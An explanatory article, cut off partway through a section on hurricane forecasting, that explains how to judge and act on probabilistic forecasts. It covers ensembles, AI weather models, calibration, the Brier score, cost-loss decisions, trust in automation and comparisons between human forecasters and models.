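# Human judgement as a safeguard when using probabilistic AI: how far to trust forecasts, weather models and advice

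## What does a probability from a machine tell you, and when should you act on it?

A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability instead of naming one outcome. The most familiar example is the "% chance of rain" in a phone app, and lenders and doctors use similar numbers to judge loans and diagnoses. Many of these forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which developers fit to large records of past cases. These models are often more accurate than the people who read their output, but they still fail, so the reader has to decide how far to trust a number and what to do about it.

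On an April evening, a fruit grower sees a forecast giving a 20% chance of frost in the orchard overnight. Running the heaters would use fuel and keep the grower up all night, but frost on open blossom can destroy much of the crop. Whether to light the heaters depends partly on the forecast and partly on what the grower could lose either way. The first step is to understand what the forecast means.

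### Where the number comes from

In weather forecasting, the probability usually comes from an ensemble, which is a set of model runs. Nobody can measure the present atmosphere exactly, so forecasters start each run from a slightly different version of it, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones a week later. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* gives 20 to 50 runs as the typical size. The probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens, so if 10 of 50 runs take the orchard below 0°C, the chance of frost is 20%.

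An event can still happen when none of the fifty forecast runs shows it, because fifty runs cannot cover everything the atmosphere might do. *Consideration of Probability*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), suggests a chance of roughly 1–2% in that case.

The same centre also runs a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS. Its 50 members come from a neural network, a program whose many internal weights developers tune on past data, rather than from the equations of physics. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how the developers add random noise to the network during training, produce four forecasts at a time and score the group against the weather that followed. The score penalises a group that misses the outcome or has too much or too little spread. Over many rounds, the network learns to turn fresh noise into a plausible range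 of weather. The probability is still a share of runs, but the width of the spread now depends largely on what the network learned from past weather. ECMWF rates the system above its physics-based ensemble on most accuracy and reliability scores up to two weeks ahead, but notes that its members spread slightly too far apart. The US weather agency NOAA combines both kinds of forecast. WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) quotes a NOAA engineer describing an ensemble of 62 runs, 31 from AI and 31 from physics-based models.

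Many tools outside the big weather centres have no ensemble. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, trained a small neural network on about a decade of daily records from Australian weather stations. The network's last step converts its result to a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the chance of rain tomorrow. That step doesn't guarantee that it rains on 90% of the days marked 0.9, and neural networks are prone to overconfidence.

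### What it is a probability of

A percentage means little unless the reader knows exactly which event it refers to. In an example from ECMWF, there may be a 70% risk of very heavy rain somewhere in Belgium but only a 10% risk at Brussels Airport. The risk also depends on the length of the period, so a 30% risk on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday may amount to a 70% risk over the three days.

Models also compute weather for boxes on a grid, which are about 25 km wide in AIFS ENS. An orchard in a hollow where cold air collects can freeze while the average temperature for its box stays above freezing. For rain, ECMWF's *Point Rainfall (from "ecPoint")* describes a product that corrects for this mismatch by converting forecasts for a box into probabilities at a single point. The product can show some risk of enough rain for a flash flood where the raw ensemble showed none.

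The number also comes without a reason. A 25% risk of temperatures below zero might mean that low cloud could clear before dawn or that arctic air could arrive, and knowing which would help a grower who can see the sky. A rise from 10% to 20% to 30% over three days does not imply 40% tomorrow, and ECMWF advises forecasters to take the latest figure as it stands.

When Cyclone Arnab approached India in October 2026, the centre's physics ensemble gave a 35% chance of landfall between the Godavari delta and the town of Yanam, and a 73% chance of at least 115.6 mm of rain in a day at the grid point nearest Visakhapatnam, according to NDTV Profit's *Cyclone Tracking With AI*. The storm came ashore near Yanam, but a single landfall, there or elsewhere, cannot show whether 35% was a good forecast. That can only be judged over many forecasts, by checking whether events given a 35% chance happen about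 35% of the time.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 30% happen about 30% of the time. Resolution is how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, captures both in one figure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

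Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower sum is better. A 20% forecast of frost adds 0.04 to it on a night without frost and 0.64 on a night with frost.

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability P. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, f the frequency of the event in that group, and b the base rate, meaning the frequency over all N forecasts. Then:

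Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n/N)(P − f)²

resolution = Σ (n/N)(f − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration, so a low value is good. Uncertainty measures how hard the task is, and the forecaster cannot change it.

Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through 64 forecasts of an unnamed event. Let the event be frost:

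| Stated chance of frost | Nights | Frosts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 18.75% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |

Frost came on 30 of the 64 nights, a base rate of 0.469. In the top row, the stated probability and the observed frequency differ by 0.25. Squared and weighted by 8/64, that gap adds 0.0078 to the reliability term, about two thirds of its 0.0115 total. The bottom row adds more to the resolution term than any other row. Its frequency is 0.406 above the base rate, which contributes 0.0206 of the 0.0613 total. The uncertainty term is 0.469 × 0.531, or 0.2490. The score is therefore 0.0115 − 0.0613 + 0.2490 = 0.1992.

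Suppose a rival forecaster announces a 46.9% chance of frost every night. Frost does come on 46.9% of those nights, so calibration is perfect and the reliability penalty is zero. Resolution is also zero, because all the nights fall into one group, whose frost frequency is the base rate. The rival scores 0.2490, exactly the uncertainty term, and the grower learns nothing about tonight that wasn't already in last year's diary. The forecasts in the table beat that score by 20%, even though they were wrong a quarter of the time when they ruled frost out. Forecasters call this fractional improvement over always forecasting the base rate the Brier skill score.

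Poor calibration is also the easier of the two faults to repair. Replacing each stated probability in the table with the observed frequency removes the penalty of 0.0115 and leaves resolution unchanged. Nizri and colleagues relabelled their rain network's output in much the same way, which cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 0.089 to 0.008 and the Brier score from 0.153 to 0.142. Relabelling adds no new information about tomorrow's weather, and the share of days the network classified correctly barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

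### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C whether or not frost comes, and an unprotected frost costs L. On a night when the chance of frost is p, protecting costs C for certain. Leaving the heaters off costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of pL. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this model to the early twentieth century and collects cost-loss ratios from real businesses: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If a grower's heaters cost $2,000 a night and a frost would do $50,000 of damage, the ratio is 0.04. At a 20% chance of frost, the grower should light the heaters, since leaving them off costs $10,000 on average. Over a hundred such nights, spread across many seasons, protection costs $200,000, while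 the twenty expected frosts would do $1 million of damage without it. The heaters will burn unnecessarily on about eighty of those nights, but lighting them was still the right decision each time given the forecast.

The user has to decide how high a probability must be before acting on it, and no forecaster can set that threshold without knowing the consequences for the user. *Increasing trust in medium-range weather forecasts* (Persson and Riddaway, 2011) gives the example of a 30% chance of rain, which will not stop anyone from hanging out the washing but matters a great deal to someone planning an outdoor exhibition of expensive art.

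The rule assumes that protection always works. If heaters save only part of the crop, L should be the damage they prevent, which raises the threshold. The rule also assumes that the user cares only about average expense over the long run. But a grower who would go bankrupt after losing one crop has good reason to act at a lower probability than C/L.

Because thresholds differ so much, a plain yes-or-no forecast serves few people well. Richardson measured this on ECMWF's five-day rain forecasts for the winter of 2001–02, which long predate the AI models. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the saving that perfect foresight would have brought, but it gave users below 0.2 or above 0.6 nothing. Ensemble probabilities, with each user acting at the right threshold, did better for everyone and helped a much wider range of users.

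For the same reason, an overall score can mislead someone choosing a forecast. The Brier skill score equals the average saving across imaginary users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the few real ratios on record are near the low end of that range. For heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, the ensemble's skill score was only 0.06, but the users it suited best got about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

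The point also applies to AI models. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares a machine-learned ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts for 2021. The two did about equally well on standard scores for temperature. The researchers then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops, and checked how closely each model's expected costs matched the costs that followed. The AI model did better for plants that die only at very low temperatures. For more sensitive plants, its lead shrank or it did worse than the physics ensemble, and changing the balance of costs had a similar effect. This shows that the better model can change with the crop, but growers can't use the results to choose a model, because the simulation used invented cost functions and grid boxes about 165 km from north to south, far too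 coarse for an orchard.

### What a wrong number costs

The cost-loss rule assumes that p is accurate. Suppose ice forms on 20% of the nights when the forecast is 10%. The grower, with a threshold of 4%, protects either way and loses nothing by the error. A road authority with the same $50,000 at stake pays $6,250 to grit, so its threshold is 12.5%. It doesn't grit at 10%, although gritting at the true 20% would save it money on average. If ice instead forms on only 2% of those nights, the grower spends money on protection that isn't worth buying, because the true chance is below the 4% threshold.

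| Stated | True frequency | Grower (threshold 4%) | Road authority (threshold 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Protects; no extra cost | Does not grit; $3,750 extra per night |
| 10% | 2% | Protects; $1,000 extra per night | Does not grit; no extra cost |

Miscalibration hurts a user only when the stated probability and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of that user's threshold for acting. The extra cost is then the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, multiplied by L.

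Such errors can cancel the whole benefit of a skilful forecast. In the example of the 64 nights, if protection costs $200 and an unprotected frost costs $1,000, the threshold for protecting is 20%. A grower who follows the stated probabilities protects on every night except the eight marked 0%, two of which bring frost. This costs $13,200, whereas protecting every night without a forecast would cost $12,800. A grower with a threshold of 60% still benefits from the same forecasts, spending $26,000 instead of the $30,000 that never protecting would cost, and relabelling the probabilities would not change any of that grower's decisions. Two frosts in eight nights is a tiny sample, though, and a real grower would want many more nights of data before relabelling the probabilities.

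Users who act at low probabilities have particular reason to check past forecasts against outcomes. ECMWF notes that raw ensemble probabilities are often too low at the low end and too high at the high end, and orchardists make their decisions at the low end. The forecaster can adjust the probabilities before issuing them, or users can leave the forecasts alone and change the probability at which they act. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method for finding that probability for a given user from past performance. Both approaches require a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

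### Three ways of using a tool

The grower could set the heaters to light automatically whenever the forecast chance of frost passes 4%. This is direct reliance, which means acting on the tool's output without a person judging it first. It is cheap and works while the grower is asleep, but its results depend on the quality of the forecast and the choice of threshold.

Or the grower could treat the 20% as one piece of evidence, then go outside, read the thermometer in the hollow and look for cloud. Weather services expect this of their own staff. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, in its edition for May 2026 onward, says that forecasters and other users "should not simply follow" the output of numerical models and should question results from many sources. The Met Office takes the same approach to AI. According to its *Exploring future forecasting*, from November 2026, its scientists are assessing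 Google's WeatherNext 3 for human forecasters to use alongside physics-based models. A person working this way will sometimes override the tool, meaning depart from its recommendation. How much the thermometer reading should change the 20% is a separate question.

A grower gets a message at midnight asking for approval to light the heaters, and taps "yes" half asleep, as on every other night. The grower is formally a human in the loop, a person who sees the tool's output and makes or approves the decision, but in practice the tool decides, and the approval adds a delay and someone to blame. Researchers call it automation bias when users defer to a system "even when contradictory evidence is available", as *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* puts it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed,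 and ran aground even though the crew on board could have stepped in.

You cannot tell from an approval rate alone whether someone weighs the evidence or just taps "yes", because a person who carefully checks an excellent tool will also approve nearly everything. The difference shows when the tool is wrong in a way that a careful person could notice.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a source to the degree that it is reliable for the kind of case at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can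 do, and distrust when it falls short. The corresponding errors in behaviour are misuse, which is relying on automation when it is not reliable enough, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See also borrow the word "resolution". A person who relies on a tool to the same moderate degree in every situation has poor resolution, like a forecaster who announces the base rate every night and is right on average but cannot tell good cases from bad ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise defines the goal as reliance that matches a system's actual capability in the conditions its users meet, whatever the overall level of trust. ECMWF reports, for example, that AIFS ENS generally beats the physics models on temperature extremes but makes some windstorms weaker than the physics ensemble does. In high mountains such as the Andes, it can also produce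 absurd values for levels of the atmosphere that would lie below the ground there. A lowland grower worried about frost should therefore rely on it more than a harbour master worried about gales.

A tool's calibration is a property of its forecasts, whether or not anyone reads them, and is separate from how well people calibrate their trust in it. Suppose a grower has learned that events this model gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time, and acts accordingly. The grower has calibrated trust in a miscalibrated tool. A neighbour who ignores a perfectly calibrated forecast because of one apparent miss last week has miscalibrated trust in a calibrated tool.

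People do not automatically trust a forecasting tool more when it improves. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 online workers rain forecasts from one of five versions of their network, including the original and the recalibrated one. Each worker saw 20 forecasts with their outcomes, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and rated their trust in the system. Reported trust did not differ noticeably between versions. Twenty days are far too few for anyone to notice that an average gap of nine percentage points has shrunk to one.

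## How can you tell whether a probabilistic source deserves trust?

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of frost and a grower's blossom freezes that night, the frost is weak evidence against the forecast. A single night can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose the grower suspects that "10%" from this source really means 20%. Frost is twice as likely if the suspicion is right, so one frost doubles the odds in its favour. Each frost-free night with the same forecast then multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, so six such nights bring them roughly back to where they started.

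### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a source gives a 30% chance on nights when frost actually comes 20% of the time. The grower keeps a diary of these nights and decides in advance to stop trusting the source if frosts are so few that a calibrated source would produce that count less than 2.5% of the time. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, supplies the rest:

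| Nights with a 30% forecast | Frosts expected if calibrated | Frosts expected at a true 20% | Distrust the source at | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 or fewer | 7% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 20 or fewer | 56% |
| 160 | 48 | 32 | 36 or fewer | 81% |
| 250 | 75 | 50 | 60 or fewer | 95% |

So it takes about 160 forecasts, all of about 30%, to have a good chance of catching a ten-point error. Catching a five-point error takes roughly four times as many. The grower from the previous section, who lights the heaters when the forecast is above 4%, would want to know whether a 5% forecast really means 3%. Finding out takes about 800 nights with a 5% forecast, more than most growers will see.

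The usual way to check calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, but Verkade (2023) points out in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram* that even a perfectly reliable system can stray from it when the sample is finite. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that no finite sample can reveal a calibration error that flips between too high and too low with every tiny change in the stated probability. Anyone who checks calibration is therefore assuming, usually reasonably, that forecasts of 30% and 31% err in similar ways.

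The table also treats each night as a separate test. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, worked out what happens when cases are linked, as when one polling error spoils the forecast in many states at once. Take N states and T elections, let σ² be the variance of a single result (right or wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between results in the same election. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

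σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Counting more states adds little information when their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty state results from one election carry less information than five independent ones. The paper's simulation for the national winner alone used a perfectly calibrated forecaster and elections that the favourite wins 89% of the time. The forecaster needed 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tossed a coin, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against a rival with 85% skill. Presidential elections are an extreme case because they come every four years. A daily rain forecast builds up a record much faster, but seven wet days under one stalled weather front are closer to one test than to seven.

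### Scores that reward honesty

Comparing two sources requires a score, and a badly chosen score can reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of frost is 20%, and the grower scores forecasts by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. Stating 20% gives an expected difference of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while stating 0% gives 0.20, so the forecaster can expect a better score by hiding the risk.

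A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper because it squares the distance. If the forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalises confident errors much more heavily. If a forecaster rules out an event that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

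### Good on average, wrong tonight

A proper score can still hide a fault that matters to one user, because it averages over all cases. Suppose a source gives a 20% chance of frost every night. Half the nights are clear, with frost on 35% of them, and half are cloudy, with frost on 5%. The source is perfectly calibrated over the season, but its forecast is too low on clear nights and too high on cloudy ones. A road authority that grits when the chance is above 12.5% will grit every night and waste money on the cloudy ones. A grower whose protection is costly, and who uses it only above 30%, will leave the blossom exposed on clear nights, when protecting it would be worth the money.

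*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check. A forecaster who fails it is clearly doing something wrong, but passing it proves little. The grower can apply a stricter test by checking calibration separately for clear and cloudy nights. But each split leaves fewer nights in each group, and the most interesting group, nights with severe frost, may contain only a handful.

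### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people want to know who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives examples. Newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake; the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

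The trouble with judging forecasts only on disasters is that it favours whoever always predicts one. Take 100 nights, each with a true 20% chance of frost, and suppose frost comes on 20 of them. An honest forecaster gives 20% every night and an alarmist gives 90%. Their average Brier scores are:

| Forecaster | The 20 nights with frost | The 80 nights without | All 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
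| Alarmist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

If a grower judges forecasters only on the nights when frost came, one who exaggerated the risk will look better than one who correctly gave a 20% chance. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if it covers all the nights, because leaving out those without frost removes the penalty for false alarms.

Lerch and colleagues showed that the same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. In their simulation, each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster. When most of the outcome is predictable, the ideal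 forecaster does better on the extremes too.

Forecasters can also learn to exploit evaluations that cover only selected days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where strawberries sell out by midday and managers ask afterwards whether the forecast had predicted it. A forecaster who faces questions only on such days has an incentive to exaggerate demand.

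One solution is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by taking every night with a stated chance of frost above 50% and counting how many had frost. Another is to fix a threshold in advance and score every case, but only on the part of the forecast beyond that threshold. This score, the threshold-weighted CRPS, is still proper. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better), even though only the top of the range was scored.

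### Why a forecast of the mean understates extremes

Many weather models, including the first successful AI models, issue a single number instead of a range. Meteorologists call these models deterministic. Developers often train the AI models to minimise squared error, and the number that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's high could be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, all equally likely, and the local record is 39°C. A forecast that gives only the mean, 38°C, shows no record, although the chance of one is 40%. Over many such days, the forecast's average error is zero. But on days that break the record, the temperature averages 41°C, so the forecast is three degrees too low on average, and on days above 41°C it is four degrees too low.

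Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the general argument. Let Z be the outcome, μ its mean given everything the forecaster knows, and u a threshold that Z may or may not exceed. Then

μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

Selecting only outcomes above a threshold u raises their average but doesn't change the forecast. Raising u widens the gap between the two or leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect forecast of the mean would therefore show larger errors on more extreme days. This holds for a fixed state of knowledge, so a graph of real data that pools many places and dates may not follow this pattern exactly.

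### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics model. It defined a record as a value more extreme than any in the same grid box and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 heat records in 2020. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on records of heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

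Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI weather models struggle to go beyond their training data. Zhang compared the problem to "an implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Co-author Sebastian Engelke told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

The arithmetic of the mean also predicts errors that grow with the record margin, so such errors are weak evidence for a ceiling. To check for the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, whether or not the record was then broken. HRES still did better, so the dilemma alone can't explain their result.

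In October, Zhang joined a follow-up by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which counted false alarms as well as misses for 2022. For heat records:

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
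| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES caught more records partly because it predicted far more of them. It did better than the AI models when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, but worse at longer lead times on a score that covered every day. The second score isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When they assessed calibration and information separately, the models carried roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every model in the same way and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. A user who can take precautions at little expense might still prefer HRES to a deterministic AI model, because that user loses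 more from a miss than from a false alarm.

A user with access to an ensemble doesn't have to make that choice. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, since they learn from the same past weather, but did not test any. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of its GenCast model with ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for GenCast than for the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues also checked tail calibration, meaning calibration for extreme events. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble's probabilities implied, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's implied.

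Wessel and colleagues' most striking figure is the share of records hotter than every member of the ensemble, which was 39–45% for the physics ensemble and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. But this figure covers only days with records, so it favours any ensemble that forecasts too wide a range or too much heat. When they applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, its share fell to 9–16%, as good as WeatherNext 2, but the corrected version predicted records too often. The Brier scores and tail calibration are better evidence. The gap also narrowed when the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings at 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of records were above the whole physics ensemble and 50–52% were above the AI ensembles, though the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

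Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind, with four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble on the threshold-weighted score, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records, three of the four were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble at two days, but the lightweight GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

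The AI models' advantage on wind shrank at longer lead times. At ten days, for winds far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. Average skill was a poor guide to skill on record winds. In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were nearly 20% worse than the physics ensemble on wind across all days, yet they beat it on wind records.

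A model can score better on weather records without giving better warning of them. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records in two-day forecasts came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. That helps anyone harmed by false alarms, but it doesn't help on the day of a record heatwave. The comparisons for the most extreme events also rest on little data. Only 28 heat cases lay more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, and some may have been neighbouring grid boxes in the same heatwave.

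The ranking can also depend on what counts as the truth. Researchers usually check global forecasts against an analysis, a gridded estimate of past weather that blends observations with a model. Many AI models learn from ERA5, an analysis that ECMWF produces with an older version of its model, while HRES starts from ECMWF's newer operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored each model against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues took one fixed set of heat records from 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against both:

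| Model | Typical error against ERA5 | Typical error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast (AI) | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |

The model that scores better changes even though the forecasts and the selected days stay the same. The same reversal appeared for heat when both models had predicted a record, which weakens the extra check by Zhang and colleagues. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either analysis. The choice of analysis also affects the ensemble results. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results, but against ERA5 the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. The two analyses also differ on which records were broken. ERA5 has 622,799 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

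The October results make it hard to argue that AI models in general cannot forecast values beyond the record. The AI ensembles seem better than the physics ensemble for heat, and the station measurements support this. For wind, which ensemble is better depends on the model and the lead time. Neither team tested record rainfall. Both ensemble comparisons cover only 2022, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics ensemble. A single-number AI forecast is still a poor warning of a record, because the number is an average.

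### What to ask of a track record

A grower choosing a frost service should ask for every forecast it issued, including those for nights without frost, with proof that each came before the outcome. A list of frosts the service predicted correctly is very weak evidence because it leaves out the errors. The grower should also compare the service's scores with those of a simple alternative, such as the local base rate or the free national forecast, on the same nights, because anyone can score well where frost is rare.

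The grower should also check what the service compared its forecasts against. A good match with a gridded analysis is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate for one orchard, so a comparison with a thermometer in a similar spot is more useful. The grower should then look at forecasts near 4%, where the decision changes, and ask how many separate cold spells they cover. These results should come from the model version now in use, because a retrained model may not have the same faults as the earlier one.

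Growers who keep their own diary should decide in advance how long to run the test. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes a forecaster who plans to check a year of data but notices a strong bias halfway through. An ordinary significance test is then no longer valid, because the forecaster chose when to test after seeing the data. Other tests are designed for continuous checking, and they suit forecasts whose faults change over time.

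A grower's records from one season can't show whether events forecast at 5% really happen 3% of the time, but they can reveal a large error. If frost follows five out of fifteen forecasts of a 10% chance, the grower has good reason to distrust the source. A calibrated source would do that badly only about 1% of the time, provided the fifteen nights didn't all fall in the same cold spell.

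## Do weather forecasters still improve on the models?

A human forecaster usually decides what goes into a public weather forecast after reading the output of several models and checking it against observations. Because forecasters could simply copy a model's output, a fair test of their skill is whether the final forecast is better than the best output they could have copied.

Forecasters have argued about their role since computer models came into use in the 1960s. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarises a 2004 forum in Seattle that drew up to 200 people. Many were uneasy about full automation, although models were improving faster than forecasters could find ways to add to them. One proposal was for forecasters to work like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and take over at critical moments. Others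 expected forecasters to spend less time making forecasts and more time explaining them, since only modest gains in accuracy seemed likely.

People at the forum also complained that average scores hide the forecaster's contribution, which matters most on the few days of dangerous weather. The complaint is reasonable, but scoring only those days would reward forecasters who predict dangerous weather too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. It is safer to select the cases where forecasters made a large change to the model's forecast and check whether the change helped.

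### What forecasters added in 2012

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, ran that check and several others on the US centre that issues national rain and temperature forecasts. They scored rain forecasts by the threat score, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and maximum temperature forecasts by the average size of the error.

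| Forecast | Compared with | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, next day | Two US models | 20–40% better |
| At least 1 inch of rain, next day | ECMWF's single run | 5–15% better |
| At least 1 inch of rain, next day | Bias-corrected blend of several models | No significant difference in 2012 |
| Maximum temperature, 3–7 days | US model with statistical correction | 4–5% better |
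| Maximum temperature, 5–7 days | Bias-corrected ECMWF ensemble mean | Significantly worse in 2012 |

Forecasters clearly improved on raw models. The main US global model, at the rate it was improving, would have needed about 13 years to match their score for next-day rain. Forecasters also improved slightly on the older kind of statistical correction, which adjusts a single model's output to fit local weather records. But they did not improve on the best automated product, which corrected the errors of several models and combined them. For next-day rain, that product was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. Novak and colleagues wrote that the results raise the question of whether human superiority "has ended".

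The forecasters' large changes are the best evidence in their favour. When they changed the statistically corrected temperature slightly, they cut the error by about 5%. When they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C), which was rare, they usually moved it in the right direction and cut the error by about 15%. This comparison selects cases by the size of the forecasters' changes, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But the forecasters could also see ECMWF's output, and some of their large changes may have just moved the forecast towards a better model than the baseline, which a computer can also do.

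Novak and colleagues still thought human judgement could help in unusual weather. Statistical correction works best on errors that repeat, and there are few past cases of rare patterns to learn from. The researchers proposed testing whether forecasters could learn to beat the best corrected guidance by starting from it and changing it only when confident. Hurricane forecasts now provide something close to that test.

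### How hurricane forecasters use models

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at intervals up to five days ahead. Forecasters have about three hours to prepare it. Many models finish too late, so software adjusts their previous runs to match the storm's current position and strength.

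Forecasters also use consensus aids, which are automated blends of several models. The simplest averages their forecasts. If one model puts a storm 60 miles west of where it ends up and another puts it 40 miles east, the average is only 10 miles off. The gain is smaller when both models err to the west, so a blend works best when its models tend not to make the same mistakes. A more elaborate blend, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct the models' known biases.

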